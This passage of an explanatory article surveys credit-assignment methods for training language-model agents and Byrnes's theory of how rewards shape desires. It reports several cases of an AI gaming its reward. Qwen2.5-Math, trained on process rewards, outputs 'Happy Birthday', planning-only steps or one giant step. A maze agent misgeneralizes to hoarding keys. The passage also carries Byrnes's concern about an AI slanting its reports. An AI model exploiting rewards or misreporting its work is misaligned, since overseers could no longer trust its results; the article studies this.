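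Long agent tasks are harder because each attempt contains more decisions, and one bad command can spoil dozens of good ones. Zhang cites experiments in which agents that got only a final score kept repeating the same safe behaviour. Difficult tasks also produce more groups of attempts with no successes. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, about 92 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain no success, and finer credit can't help with those groups.

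### Trying again from the middle

Unlike most environments, text lets one return to an earlier state, by giving the model the same text again. Kazemnejad and colleagues used this in VinePPO to replace PPO's value network. At each step of a solution, VinePPO has the model finish the solution nine times from there and takes the share of correct answers as the value. The change in value from one step to the next becomes the credit for every token in the step. The model doesn't train on the extra solutions.

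The researchers trained two models, RhoMath with 1.1 billion parameters and DeepSeekMath with 7 billion, on grade-school math problems (GSM8K) and competition math problems (MATH). VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and several simpler methods on both. Each round of VinePPO training took up to twice as long as PPO's for the larger model and up to five times as long for the smaller one. But VinePPO needed far fewer rounds, so it matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of PPO's time for the larger model and one-third for the smaller. The researchers had tuned the settings for PPO and reused them unchanged for VinePPO.

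They also checked the value network against a more accurate estimate based on 256 continuations from each step. For most of training, the network picked the best of five sampled next steps only slightly more often than chance. Yet it looked well trained by the usual measure, explaining 70 to 90 per cent of the variation in scores. A network can probably do that largely by telling easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help it compare two steps in the same solution. If so, GRPO loses little by dropping the value network.

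Nine continuations give only a rough estimate of the value. If the true chance of success is 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of 0.17, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.24. In the five-step example, VinePPO would usually detect the slip and its correction, but the last step's advantage of 0.1 would be too small to distinguish from noise.

Hu and colleagues' method, ProbePO, therefore estimates success rates at fewer points. It samples eight continuations at a few of the points where the model was most uncertain about what to write next, and pulls each estimate towards the group's average so that it relies less on each measurement. If six of the eight continuations succeed and the group average is 0.5, the estimate becomes (6 + 4 × 0.5) / 12 = 0.67 instead of 0.75. ProbePO then raises GRPO's credit in some parts of the answer and lowers it in others,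 leaving the average over the whole answer unchanged.

ProbePO beat GRPO on all six maths benchmarks for each of three models, by an average of 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points. Choosing the places at random lowered average accuracy by 1.3 points in a separate test, and leaving out the adjustment towards the group average lowered it by about as much. Uncertainty is only a weak guide to where the important choices are, with a correlation of about 0.27, but it requires no extra computation.

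### Marking every step

A *process reward model* is a network that scores each step as the language model writes it. In one common version, people mark the steps of many solutions as right or wrong, and the network learns to predict their marks. Other versions produce the marks automatically by sampling continuations. The network gives feedback even when every final answer in a group is wrong, and it does so without sampling extra continuations while the language model is being trained.

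Scoring each step also gives the model something to exploit. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on human marks and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They first used the standard objective, which is to maximise the sum of future rewards. Training collapsed at about training step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30 per cent, from 39.5 per cent before training. Reasoning steps that planned an approach scored higher than those that solved the problem, so the model learned to plan without solving the problem.

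A sum invites this because every extra step with a positive mark raises it. Their alternative, PURE, uses the *lowest* mark instead. Suppose a solution has four steps:

| Step | Mark | Return as a sum | Return as a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| 2 | +0.7 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The sum strongly reinforces the first step even though the solution goes wrong. Three more planning steps marked +0.8 would raise the sum by 2.4 and leave the minimum unchanged. Adding steps also does not by itself raise the total when credit is based on changes in the chance of success, as in VinePPO. That total depends only on the starting chance and the final result, because the intermediate values cancel, much as the added terms do in potential-based shaping.

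With the minimum, the process reward model raised average accuracy to 49.3 per cent, about the same as training on final answers alone (48.3 per cent). Runs that used process rewards took about 30 per cent as many steps to reach a given accuracy. Combining the two kinds of reward gave the highest average accuracy, 53.3 per cent, even though only a tenth of the problems had known answers. Most of this gain came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60 to 82.5 per cent. Over the other four, the combination led by less than a point. But it also led by 2 to 4 points on average with two other starting models.

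Using the minimum only delayed the exploitation. At training step 270, the model trained on process rewards alone began to replace its solutions with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it scored these as harmless first steps even though no solution followed. A different baseline penalised solutions with more steps, which led to a third exploit in which the model wrote everything as one very long step. Cheng and colleagues concluded that exploitation is inevitable when a process reward model is the only source of reward, at least with current designs.

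Checking final answers also has weaknesses. In a run that combined these checks with doubled process rewards, the checker accepted some long, repetitive answers because they ended correctly. Training collapsed within five updates.

### Credit for turns

Process reward models are harder to use for agents, because nobody can mark a search query as right or wrong without knowing what the search will return. A learned critic can instead predict the final result from each point in the attempt. *ArCHer* (2024) runs two learning algorithms at once, one that treats each complete message as an action and another that works on the tokens within it. In a conversation of 20 messages with 100 tokens each, the message-level algorithm passes credit back over 20 steps instead of 2,000. The method outperformed earlier ones on a range of conversation and agent tasks, with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

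Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, found a way to compare actions without a critic or extra attempts. Agents that attempt the same task several times often arrive at the same web page or the same room. Their method, GiGPO, finds these repeated states and compares what happened after each visit. Suppose two attempts to buy a product reach the same page of search results. In one, the agent opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right item and buys it. In the other, the agent moves to the next page and never finds the product. With a discount factor of 0.9, the comparison gives:

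| Action on the results page | Discounted return | Credit (return minus the average of 0.54) |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the right item | 0.9 | +0.36 |
| Opens the wrong item | 0.73 | +0.19 |
| Goes to the next page | 0 | −0.54 |

GiGPO adds this credit to GRPO's credit for the whole attempt. The ranking is sensible, but opening the wrong item still gets positive credit because the agent recovered from the mistake. More visits to the page would correct this. If a state never recurs, GiGPO has no other actions to compare and uses only GRPO's credit.

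The researchers tested GiGPO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. The last row is a method from 2026 that uses hindsight:

| Method | ALFWorld success (%) | WebShop success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| HCAPO | 91.4 | 73.8 |

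*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HCAPO. After a successful attempt, HCAPO gives the model a description of the outcome and calculates how probable each of its actions is given that outcome. More probable actions get more credit. This step takes about 8 per cent of training time because the model only scores existing text. HCAPO's lead over GRPO is larger than the variation between training runs, but its lead over GiGPO is smaller than that variation. The other methods' scores were taken from earlier papers.

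HCAPO divides an action's hindsight probability by the average hindsight probability of all actions in the attempt. The original hindsight method divides by the probability the agent gave the action beforehand, which the HCAPO researchers considered too hard to calculate. Suppose three actions have hindsight probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5, which average 0.8. HCAPO gives the first two a ratio of 1.19 and the third 0.63. But if the first two were routine actions that the model would have taken anyway, their true ratio is 1. If the third was an inspired move with a prior probability of 0.1, its true ratio is 5. HCAPO would favour the routine actions and give the inspired one no bonus.

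*GraphHCA* (2026) avoids this substitution by using the other side of the hindsight equation, the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. It therefore needs to estimate only one number for each state. In the five-step example, the step that finds a good method would get a ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

*Self-Credit* (2026) relies even more on the model's own judgment. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their progress to save space, and in this method each summary cites the turns that mattered most. The method then compares cited actions in successful and failed attempts, and gives the cited turns more credit. It outperformed other ways of training agents on search and research tasks.

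When several models work together, training also has to divide the credit among them. Suppose one model plans a program, another writes it, a third tests it, and all three get the same reward. If the program works, a useless message from the planner gets as much credit as the test that found the bug. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes a method called C3 that removes or replaces one message at a time and estimates how the result would change. The computation required grows with the number of messages and the length of the exchange. With 100 messages and eight trials for each, the method needs 800 trials for a single attempt. Removing messages individually also double-counts results that depend on several of them, a problem that Shapley values address.

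### When the transcript can't show what helped

Several of these methods judge an action from a record of the attempt, but sometimes the record lacks the information needed to judge it. Zhang's hidden-coin proof, described earlier with a demonstrator and two levers, applies to any record that omits something the decision depended on. Suppose an engineer restarts a server only when a warning light is on, every job succeeds, and the logs leave out the light. The light determined both the action and the circumstances in which it took place, so even a better judge with more of these logs couldn't tell whether restarting helped or hurt. A model that learns from its own attempts avoids this problem if the training record includes everything the model saw when it acted.

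Restoring the exact earlier state solves the problem. One saves the state of the server just before the decision, runs the job once with a restart and once without, and repeats this for many saved states. If jobs succeed more often with the restart, restarting helps. Zhang proves that the average difference in score is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect, provided that both runs start from the same state and continue with the same policy, scoring and sources of randomness.

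The estimate applies only under those conditions. Restarting may help a model a lot if it can't diagnose the fault, and not at all if it can. The estimate also depends on which alternative one tries.

When a model only reasons, giving it the same text again nearly restores the state. Zhang cites evidence that even this can introduce some noise, because it doesn't reproduce the model's internal state exactly, and recommends running identical branches to measure the noise. Restoring the state is harder with agents, because a repeated prompt can't bring back a deleted file, and a live website may have changed since the attempt. A judge that reads the transcript can still be useful, but its scores are predictions about what would have happened.

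### Does finer credit help at equal cost?

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes PROVER, a method that combines a judge with restored states. The judge, a second language model, compares a successful attempt with failed ones and proposes a short stretch of turns that may explain the success. The algorithm then restores the simulated environment to its states before and after that stretch and runs eight new attempts from each. If the success rate is higher from the later state, the stretch gets the difference between the two rates as extra credit.

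These runs use computing power that GRPO could spend on more attempts, so the researchers also gave GRPO the same number of extra attempts. They tested two small models on ALFWorld, WebShop and SearchQA, a set of questions that an agent answers by searching a collection of documents:

| Method | Average score, 2 billion parameters | Average score, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
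| GRPO with extra attempts | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| GiGPO | 55.5 | 59.9 |
| PROVER | 59.4 | 64.4 |

The extra attempts didn't help GRPO, while PROVER gained about 4 to 5 points over ordinary GRPO. That gain depended on choosing which turns to test. With the larger model, the same procedure applied to random stretches of turns averaged 59.7, slightly below GRPO.

The comparison isn't perfectly equal, because running PROVER's judge takes extra compute. Each training step took 10 per cent longer than GRPO's on ALFWorld and 62 per cent longer on SearchQA. Keeping only positive results also lets some useless stretches through. If the true success rate is 50 per cent both before and after a stretch, the measured rate will still be higher afterwards in about 40 per cent of tests, by chance alone.

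GiGPO did much worse against GRPO here than in its original tests, where it led by 7 to 14 points. One reason may be that GRPO already succeeded in 84 and 94 per cent of ALFWorld tasks with the newer models, which left less room for improvement. VinePPO also lost its advantage in a retest. Hu and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath on the same problems with three methods, and VinePPO averaged 17.3 per cent over six benchmarks, compared with 17.6 for GRPO and 19.3 for ProbePO. Researchers usually have more reason to tune their own method than its rivals, so both original papers and retests by competitors deserve some caution.

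The comparisons that control for cost most directly are these:

| Comparison | What the researchers kept equal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VinePPO and PPO (Kazemnejad and colleagues) | Hardware | VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in one-third to two-thirds of the time |
| ProbePO and GRPO (Hu and colleagues) | Hardware and training time, about 11 hours | ProbePO ahead by 2.0 points |
| PROVER and GRPO with extra attempts (Jung and colleagues) | Number of attempts, but not the cost of the judge | PROVER ahead by 5.8 and 4.6 points |

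Finer credit can therefore be worth the extra effort, but the gains are modest and depend on where the algorithm takes its measurements. More data can sometimes produce much of the same gain. In *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026), a method with finer credit scored 61.7 and GRPO scored 57.5. Increasing GRPO's batch from 4 × 4 to 8 × 8 raised its score to 60.2 and closed almost two-thirds of the gap, although this was a single run.

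Finer credit is also noisier. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore mixes credit for the step with credit for the whole attempt, in proportions that depend on how improbable the model's response was. Most of the successful methods above make a similar compromise by adding a correction to GRPO instead of replacing it. *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) warns that the instability could outweigh the benefits over long training. PROVER's tests lasted only 100 updates, so they can't rule this out.

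Microsoft researchers worked on PROVER, Meta researchers on ProbePO and Tencent researchers on HCAPO, all in 2026. All three teams trained open models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and their results may not carry over to the much larger models behind commercial agents. Their agent tasks were also short. An ALFWorld attempt takes at most 50 steps and about 20,000 tokens, less than a sixth of the average in the software-repair tasks. Uniform credit should be weakest on those longer tasks, but a simulator that can restore every earlier state is also harder to build for them.

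## How does a reward make a learned concept attractive?

When training credits a token, a language model becomes more likely to produce that token. A reward can also change what a learner wants, by attaching value to a concept. The critic in the world-model example did this when it learned to add 10 to the value of any situation where the agent held a key. Steven Byrnes thinks human desires form in a similar way, and that an AI built on the brain's principles would acquire its goals like this too. He published an early version of this hypothesis in 2021 and revised it in January 2026. He presents it as his current belief, not as a consensus among neuroscientists.

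### Thoughts, assessors and innate circuits

| Part | Main location, according to Byrnes | What it does | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought generator | Cortex | Holds the world model and produces thoughts | Errors in predicting sensory input, and valence |
| Assessors | Striatum and amygdala, among others | Predict bodily reactions and valence from the current thought | Corrections from the innate circuits |
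| Innate circuits | Hypothalamus and brainstem | Trigger reactions, set the actual valence and send corrections | Little or nothing |

A *thought* here means everything on a person's mind at one moment, such as sights, memories and plans, including the parts they are barely aware of. There may be hundreds of assessors or more, each predicting a different signal, such as salivation or goosebumps.

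Innate circuits can't contain rules about cake or tax law, because each person's brain forms those concepts during life and stores them differently. The assessors solve this problem by translating any thought into a short list of predictions that innate circuits can use.

Those innate circuits then set the valence. A thought with positive valence persists and can drive action, while one with negative valence is replaced by another. When the circuits have no information of their own, such as a taste or pain signal, they use the assessor's guess. That guess can then serve as the target for the prediction a moment earlier, so valence spreads back from a reward much as value does in temporal-difference learning.

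### The first bite of cake

Byrnes gives the example of his first slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake with cream and marzipan. As he lifted the fork, his assessors predicted a mildly pleasant reaction. He might have said and believed that the cake would be delicious, but that belief was in his world model and had little effect on the assessors.

The taste signal then went to both the cortex and the brainstem. The cortex used it to update the world model. In the brainstem, innate circuits triggered salivation, hormone release, a change in heart rate and strongly positive valence. This reaction was much stronger than the assessors had predicted, so the innate circuits sent a correction, and the assessors learned to predict a strong reaction the next time he was about to eat this cake.

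Byrnes thinks the correction works roughly like gradient descent. In the simplest version, the predicted valence $V$ is a weighted sum over concepts:

$$V = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad \Delta w_i = \alpha\,(v - V)\,x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is how active concept $i$ is, $w_i$ is the valence attached to it, and $v$ is the actual valence. Suppose the predicted valence is 2, the actual valence is 10 and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.5:

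| Concept | Activity | Valence before | Change | Valence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating prinsesstårta | 1 | 2 | +4 | 6 |
| The café | 0.2 | 0 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| Tomorrow's dentist appointment | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |

This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with concepts in place of lights and noises. Each part of the thought active at the moment of correction gets credit in proportion to how active that part is. A concept can get credit even if it had nothing to do with the reward. Someone who wins a prize may credit their hard work or the lucky underwear they had on, depending on which they were thinking about.

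The same concept can become aversive when the body's state changes. A nauseous person may feel reluctant even to order a cake for next week, although they know they'll enjoy it then. According to Byrnes, an assessor predicts that the thought will lead to eating, and the innate circuits respond to that prediction with negative valence.

Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge tested a similar case in rats, teaching them that a lever's appearance meant an unpleasantly salty spray in the mouth. When the researchers later made the rats short of salt for the first time, the lever attracted them immediately, before they had tasted the salt in that state. A separate prediction of salt, combined with the body's current need for it, explains the reversal, whereas a single stored valence would still have been negative. But Byrnes, who discusses such findings in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*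 (2024), thinks rodents rely on valence alone when the consequences are more than a few seconds away. He is less sure about humans.

### Why one can like only what one can represent

If the world model has no concept of something, the formula has no $x_i$ for it and no weight to change. Byrnes concludes that a person can't like or dislike a pattern they have never conceived of, even if they would enjoy it the first time they encountered it. They also can't plan to bring it about.

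A reader objected that someone who loves two kinds of cat would surely love a third, and so in a sense already likes it. Byrnes answered that they *would* like it if they thought of it. Few people would say they found their partner cute a year before learning that the partner existed. The new cat can still be attractive at first sight because it activates their existing concept of a cat, just as a steel key inherited its value from brass ones.

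If an AI learns its world model from scratch, a reward given early in training can't attach to the concept of a person, because the AI hasn't learned that concept yet. The reward attaches to whatever concepts the AI does have. Later, its concepts may still differ from ours. People can want things defined by concepts that match nothing in the world, such as pleasing a ghost, and an AI with a different world model may have no equivalent of those concepts.

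### What decides which thought gets the credit

The basic rule allows for built-in assumptions, because an assessor can use only the inputs it receives. An assessor connected only to the visual cortex would have to credit something visual. Byrnes suggests that rats readily blame nausea on a taste but not on a sound because the assessor that predicts nausea may receive taste signals but no sound signals. Restricting the inputs in this way speeds up learning when the excluded inputs are in fact irrelevant.

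Which thought gets the credit also depends on when the correction arrives. Suppose you are walking down the street thinking about a television programme when somebody punches you in the back. If the correction reached your assessors immediately, you would brace for a punch whenever you thought of the programme. Byrnes thinks the brain mostly avoids this by switching your thoughts to the pain and its source before the correction arrives, though a faint association with the programme may form. Taste aversion is an exception, in which the credit goes to neurons that have carried a chemical tag for hours.

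An early explanation also has an advantage over later ones, as in blocking, because an accurate prediction leaves no error to learn from. A later explanation can replace it only if it predicts more accurately. If the lucky underwear came to mind at each of the first few wins, hard work would get little credit until a win without the underwear, or a loss with it, produced a new error.

Byrnes also argues that people can't directly choose what gets the credit. If they could, they might decide to feel good about everything, including danger. But they can influence it somewhat by steering their thoughts. Someone who can't cry at will may manage it by imagining kittens shivering in the rain. Similarly, a person who wants to like something they hate might succeed by thinking the right thoughts at the right time, although this takes skill.

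### Keeping reward away from perception

On this account, reward controls what a person finds attractive but not what they perceive. Byrnes explained why in an earlier essay, *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021). He imagines a man, Ned, whose whole brain learns by one rule. After something bad happens, backpropagation changes every synapse to make a repeat less likely. Ned is camping in the outback when a scuttling noise wakes him. He opens his eyes and sees an enormous spider rushing at him.

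The rule makes camping less appealing, which is useful. It also makes Ned less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. All three changes reduce the number of frights, but only staying at home keeps him away from the spider. Suppose Ned goes camping on half of all weekends, opens his eyes 80 per cent of the time when a spider approaches, and recognizes it 90 per cent of the time. His chance of a fright on a weekend when a spider comes is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Halving any of these three probabilities halves his chance of a fright.

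A learner therefore needs a separate training signal for perception, one that depends on whether its predictions come true. Demski thought a predictive part would need this protection from an acting part. Byrnes says that early sensory processing in the brain seems to learn by prediction alone, and that the innate circuits hardly learn at all. If those circuits learned to maximize the rewards they calculate, they could simply calculate higher ones.

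The separation isn't complete, because reward can make someone want to study a subject, which then changes what they know. It can also make a thought so unpleasant that the person drops it, and Byrnes partly attributes motivated reasoning to this.

Different kinds of action may also need different rewards. A young songbird should be rewarded for singing well, but it should also practise more when it sings badly, and one reward signal can't do both. According to the essay, one part of a bird's brain learns which notes to sing from a signal that rises with the quality of the song, while another part decides when to practise.

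Byrnes extends the argument to an AI that designs solar panels and reports on its work. If the same reward trained both its designs and its reports, the AI might learn to say whatever helped the project. He suggests training the reports with a separate reward for clear and honest communication, but says he has no specific plan for doing so.

### The objection from fantasy

Liking cake is of little use unless it leads a person to get some. Byrnes describes a series of thoughts: idly musing about cake, considering a possible plan to get some, firmly deciding to do it, and bringing a forkful to the mouth. Each thought is more realistic than the last and has a higher valence, so the person tends to move from one to the next and end up eating cake.

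An earlier version of the account relied on how strongly each thought activated the concept of eating cake. Eli Tyre commented that vividly imagining the cake probably activates the concept far more than a dull plan does, such as one that starts with looking up a cash machine on a map to get money for eggs and milk. If eating cake has a valence of 10, and the fantasy activates the concept at 0.9 and the map at 0.1, the fantasy scores 9 and the map scores 1. The person would then daydream instead of following the plan, but in practice people do go and buy the eggs.

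In the revised version, the assessors can use any signal in the cortex that separates workable plans from fantasies. Byrnes reasons that such signals must exist because people can tell the two apart. The assessors would learn early in life that realistic thoughts often come just before the real thing, and that less realistic thoughts often come before more realistic ones. Suppose eating the cake is worth 10, a workable plan succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and a fantasy turns into a workable plan 10 per cent of the time. The plan is then worth 8 and the fantasy 0.8, so the fantasy keeps some appeal. Fantasies may also be pleasant in themselves, because imagining something can trigger the innate reactions directly.

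This answers Tyre's objection but makes the account harder to test. Nobody has identified the signal, so the theory predicts only that the brain contains some difference between plans and fantasies. Byrnes still suspects that strength of activation is part of the difference. He cites a 2025 study by Nadine Dijkstra, Stephen Fleming and colleagues, but that study is about how people tell imagined images from real ones, not plans from fantasies. He also has a reason to leave the details vague, since he would prefer that nobody work out how the cortex builds its world model until AI safety research has made much more progress.

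Another reader asked why people don't drift from the thought of cake to some equally pleasant thought, such as lying under a weighted blanket, and never get anything done. Byrnes replied that a blanket is pleasant mainly when one gets under it, and that the mind soon wanders. That may be true of most people, but his only evidence is introspection.

### Experiments on imagined rewards

If the active thought gets the credit, a pleasant reaction to something imagined should make the imagined thing more attractive. *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error* (Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 49 people. Each person named acquaintances they felt neutral about. In a brain scanner, they repeatedly chose between two of these acquaintances and spent eight seconds imagining an encounter with the one they chose. For some acquaintances, 80 per cent of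 the scenarios were pleasant, such as birthday wishes. For others, only 30 per cent were, and the rest included the person returning a borrowed bike broken.

People came to prefer the first group. Their liking for those acquaintances also rose compared with others they hadn't imagined, while their liking for the second group didn't change. A prediction-error model explained their choices better than rival models, and activity in the ventral striatum tracked the model's prediction errors.

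In most scenarios, the acquaintance didn't cause the pleasant event. They gained credit just by being in the thought, as Byrnes's rule predicts. But people chose the first group more often and so imagined them more often, which can increase liking by itself. The experiment also shows that a fantasy can change what someone likes even if they don't plan to act on it. It didn't compare fantasies with plans, so it can't settle Tyre's objection.

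An earlier drug experiment provides causal evidence. In *Dopamine Enhances Expectation of Pleasure in Humans* (Sharot, Shiner and colleagues, 2009), 61 people rated 80 holiday destinations and then imagined visiting them. Everyone imagined the first half after taking a placebo. For the second half, 29 people took levodopa and the others took another placebo. The next day, the levodopa group expected more pleasure from the places they had imagined on the drug than from those they had imagined on placebo, although levodopa hadn't made them happier at the time. The placebo group showed no such difference between the two halves.

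But the drug acted for the whole session, so the experiment can't show that credit goes to the thought a person had at a particular second. The increase was clear only for the destinations that people later chose. Sharot and colleagues acknowledge that levodopa may have strengthened people's memories of what they had imagined, instead of directly changing how much they valued it.

A person may not have to be conscious of a concept for a reward to make it attractive. *Current Status of Neurofeedback for Post-traumatic Stress Disorder* describes an experiment by Koizumi and colleagues on people who had learned to fear certain stimuli. The researchers told them to regulate their brain activity "somehow" and rewarded them when it resembled the pattern for one of the feared stimuli. The participants didn't know what the target was, yet they later had a weaker physical fear response to that stimulus.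 This fits Byrnes's broad definition of a thought. But repeatedly activating the pattern without harm might have reduced the fear even without the reward.

The support for the account is therefore uneven:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Innate circuits respond to tastes and other stimuli | Anatomy and animal experiments |
| A reaction changes the value of what a person is imagining | Experiments on people, with other explanations still open |
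| Rats associate some causes and effects more easily than others | Experiments; the explanation by limited inputs is Byrnes's conjecture |
| The thought switches to the cause before the correction arrives | Inference from how rarely people form absurd associations |
| People can't directly choose what to like | Introspection and an evolutionary argument |
| Thoughts become more attractive as they become more realistic | Introspection |

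### Rewards as evidence about value

On Byrnes's account, a reward creates an attraction by changing the assessors. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, proposes instead that a reward is evidence. In standard reinforcement learning, one number, the reward, both trains the agent and defines its goal. De Font-Reaulx argues that the signals people learn from don't also define their ultimate aims. Those signals are simple and innate, and if they were our ultimate aims, science and love would be only means to food, sex and safety. Acquired goals can't fill both roles either, because explaining how we learned them would require an earlier aim.

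De Font-Reaulx proposes that the mind tries to estimate a hidden quantity, *basic value*, and treats reward signals as observations of it. Similarly, we use light on the retina to judge how far away an object is, but our judgment is about the distance rather than the light. De Font-Reaulx's University of Michigan dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value* (2026), compares value to weight, which people also take to exist independently of them.

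If rewards are evidence of value, other evidence should count too. Someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even without tasting it. Suppose they think the donut's basic value is either 8 or 2, with equal probability, so their estimate is 5. The reward of a sweet first bite is twice as likely if the value is 8, so it raises the probability of 8 to two-thirds and the estimate to 6. If they then read the calorie count, which is three times as likely if the value is 2, the same rule lowers the probability of 8 to 0.4 and the estimate to 4.4.

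Ordinary temporal-difference learning remains a special case. It still finds the right values if the reward signal $o$ is correct on average, which means that

$$\mathbb{E}[\,o \mid s, a, s'\,] = u_\theta(s, a, s')$$

where $u_\theta$ is the basic value of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$. It fails if the signal is consistently misleading, for example if basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. In an online comment under the name paul dfr, de Font-Reaulx adds that an agent unsure of its signal has a reason to avoid irreversible actions, since it might later find that it had misjudged what was valuable.

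John Wentworth and David Lorell had made a similar proposal in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought* (2024). Their example is someone who enjoys a dish called escamoles, then feels disgusted to learn that it is made of ant larvae. On reflection, they attribute the disgust to an inborn aversion to eating insects. This makes the disgust weaker evidence about what they value, so they partly restore their opinion of the dish. In the same way, learning that the sprinklers were on makes a wet pavement weaker evidence of rain.

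One commenter objected that learning *about* something implies there is a fact to converge on, whereas desires may just keep shifting. The answer was that the brain can reason as if its values were a fact, whether or not they are. De Font-Reaulx similarly leaves open whether anything in the world makes our estimates of value accurate. Another commenter described someone who loves singing but finds it meaningless while ill. Perhaps the illness distorts the signal, or perhaps the person values singing only when healthy. The person's feelings fit both explanations equally well, so the theory needs a further assumption about which signals to trust.

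Byrnes's account can also explain why reading the label makes the donut less attractive. The label adds a new concept to the thought. If "donut" has a valence of 6 and "600 calories" has −2, the combined thought has a valence of 4, although neither weight has changed. The accounts differ on what should happen when the person later thinks of donuts but not of calories. On the simplest version of Byrnes's account, the full attraction returns at first. If the label was instead evidence that changed the estimate itself, the donut should stay less attractive. An experiment could test this by measuring how much people want a food while distracting them from what they have read about it. De Font-Reaulx's talk supports its view with philosophical argument and a formal model, but reports no such experiment.

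## How can an agent come to want things that were never rewarded?

According to Byrnes, a reward makes a concept attractive if the concept is active when the reward arrives. But animals and artificial agents also pursue things that have never brought them a reward. Some of these predict a reward or help to get one, and others are connected to a reward only through what the agent knows about the world. A change in the body can make something attractive even if it was always unpleasant before. An agent may also pursue something that merely happened to be present whenever a reward arrived.

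### Cues and means

An animal will often work for a cue that has come before food, even if the work produces only the cue. Psychologists call such a cue a *conditioned reinforcer*. In *second-order conditioning*, a light comes before food, and later a sound comes before the light without any food, so the sound gains value too. In 2017, Melissa Sharpe, Hannah Batchelor and Geoffrey Schoenbaum let rats press levers that produced only a cue. The rats pressed for cues that had come before food, and also for second-order cues, which had come only before the food cues.

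Temporal-difference learning explains this because its prediction error includes predicted value as well as reward. Suppose the light has a value of 10 and the sound a value of 0. When the light follows the sound, the error is +10, and a learning rate of 0.5 raises the sound's value to 5. But no food follows, so the light's value falls to 5. It falls to 2.5 on the next trial, and from the third trial onwards the sound loses value too.

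A means to a reward also loses its value gradually when it stops being useful. Suppose the door in the key task no longer gives a reward, but the agent still takes the key every time. With one-step learning, no apples and a learning rate of 0.5, the key keeps its full value of 10 for four attempts. Its value falls to 5 after nine attempts and below 1 after fourteen. An agent that plans with a world model could stop valuing the key as soon as it learned that someone had changed the lock.

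*Devaluation* experiments test which kind of learner an animal resembles. In a 1982 study by Christopher Adams, rats pressed a lever for sugar pellets. He then gave them pellets away from the lever and made them ill. In the final test the lever produced nothing, so the rats had to rely on what they already knew. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less than rats with no reason to dislike the pellets, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much. The extra practice seems to have made pressing independent of the pellets' value. The effect may not carry over to people, since in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce it in human volunteers.

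Distance from the reward also matters. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, cite experiments in which devaluing a food immediately weakened rats' responses to a cue for that food, but had less effect on a second-order cue, which had been paired with the first cue rather than with the food. They add that an animal that keeps responding may still be working toward an outcome. After long training, it may expect "something tasty" rather than a particular food. Making that food unappealing by pairing it with illness would then leave the general expectation intact, and the animal would keep working. Under this hypothesis, which Dayan and Berridge call *defocusing*, it is hard to tell whether an animal is acting from habit or planning for an outcome it represents only vaguely.

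Artificial agents can also overvalue a means to a reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest gave a reward and used up a key, while picking up a key gave no reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the attempt trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was carrying.

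The agent did not learn during the test, so it could not correct the value it placed on keys. Further training in the new mazes would probably have lowered that value. There are therefore at least two reasons an agent might keep valuing a means that is no longer useful: it updates slowly, or it has stopped learning.

### Links that only a world model supplies

Reversing the two stages of second-order conditioning gives *sensory preconditioning*:

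| | First stage | Second stage | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order conditioning | Light, then food | Sound, then light | Sound |
| Sensory preconditioning | Sound, then light | Light, then food | Sound |

With the stages reversed, the light has no value yet when it follows the sound. The prediction error is zero, so temporal-difference learning assigns no value to the sound. The sound doesn't occur in the second stage, so it can't gain value there either. An animal that responds to the sound as a signal for food must have learned that the light follows the sound, and later combined this with learning that food follows the light.

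In 2012, Jones, Schoenbaum and colleagues found that rats went to the food cup when they heard a cue linked to food only through another cue. Temporarily switching off the orbitofrontal cortex abolished this response but not the response to cues that had come directly before food. The brain therefore seems to handle direct and indirect links at least partly differently.

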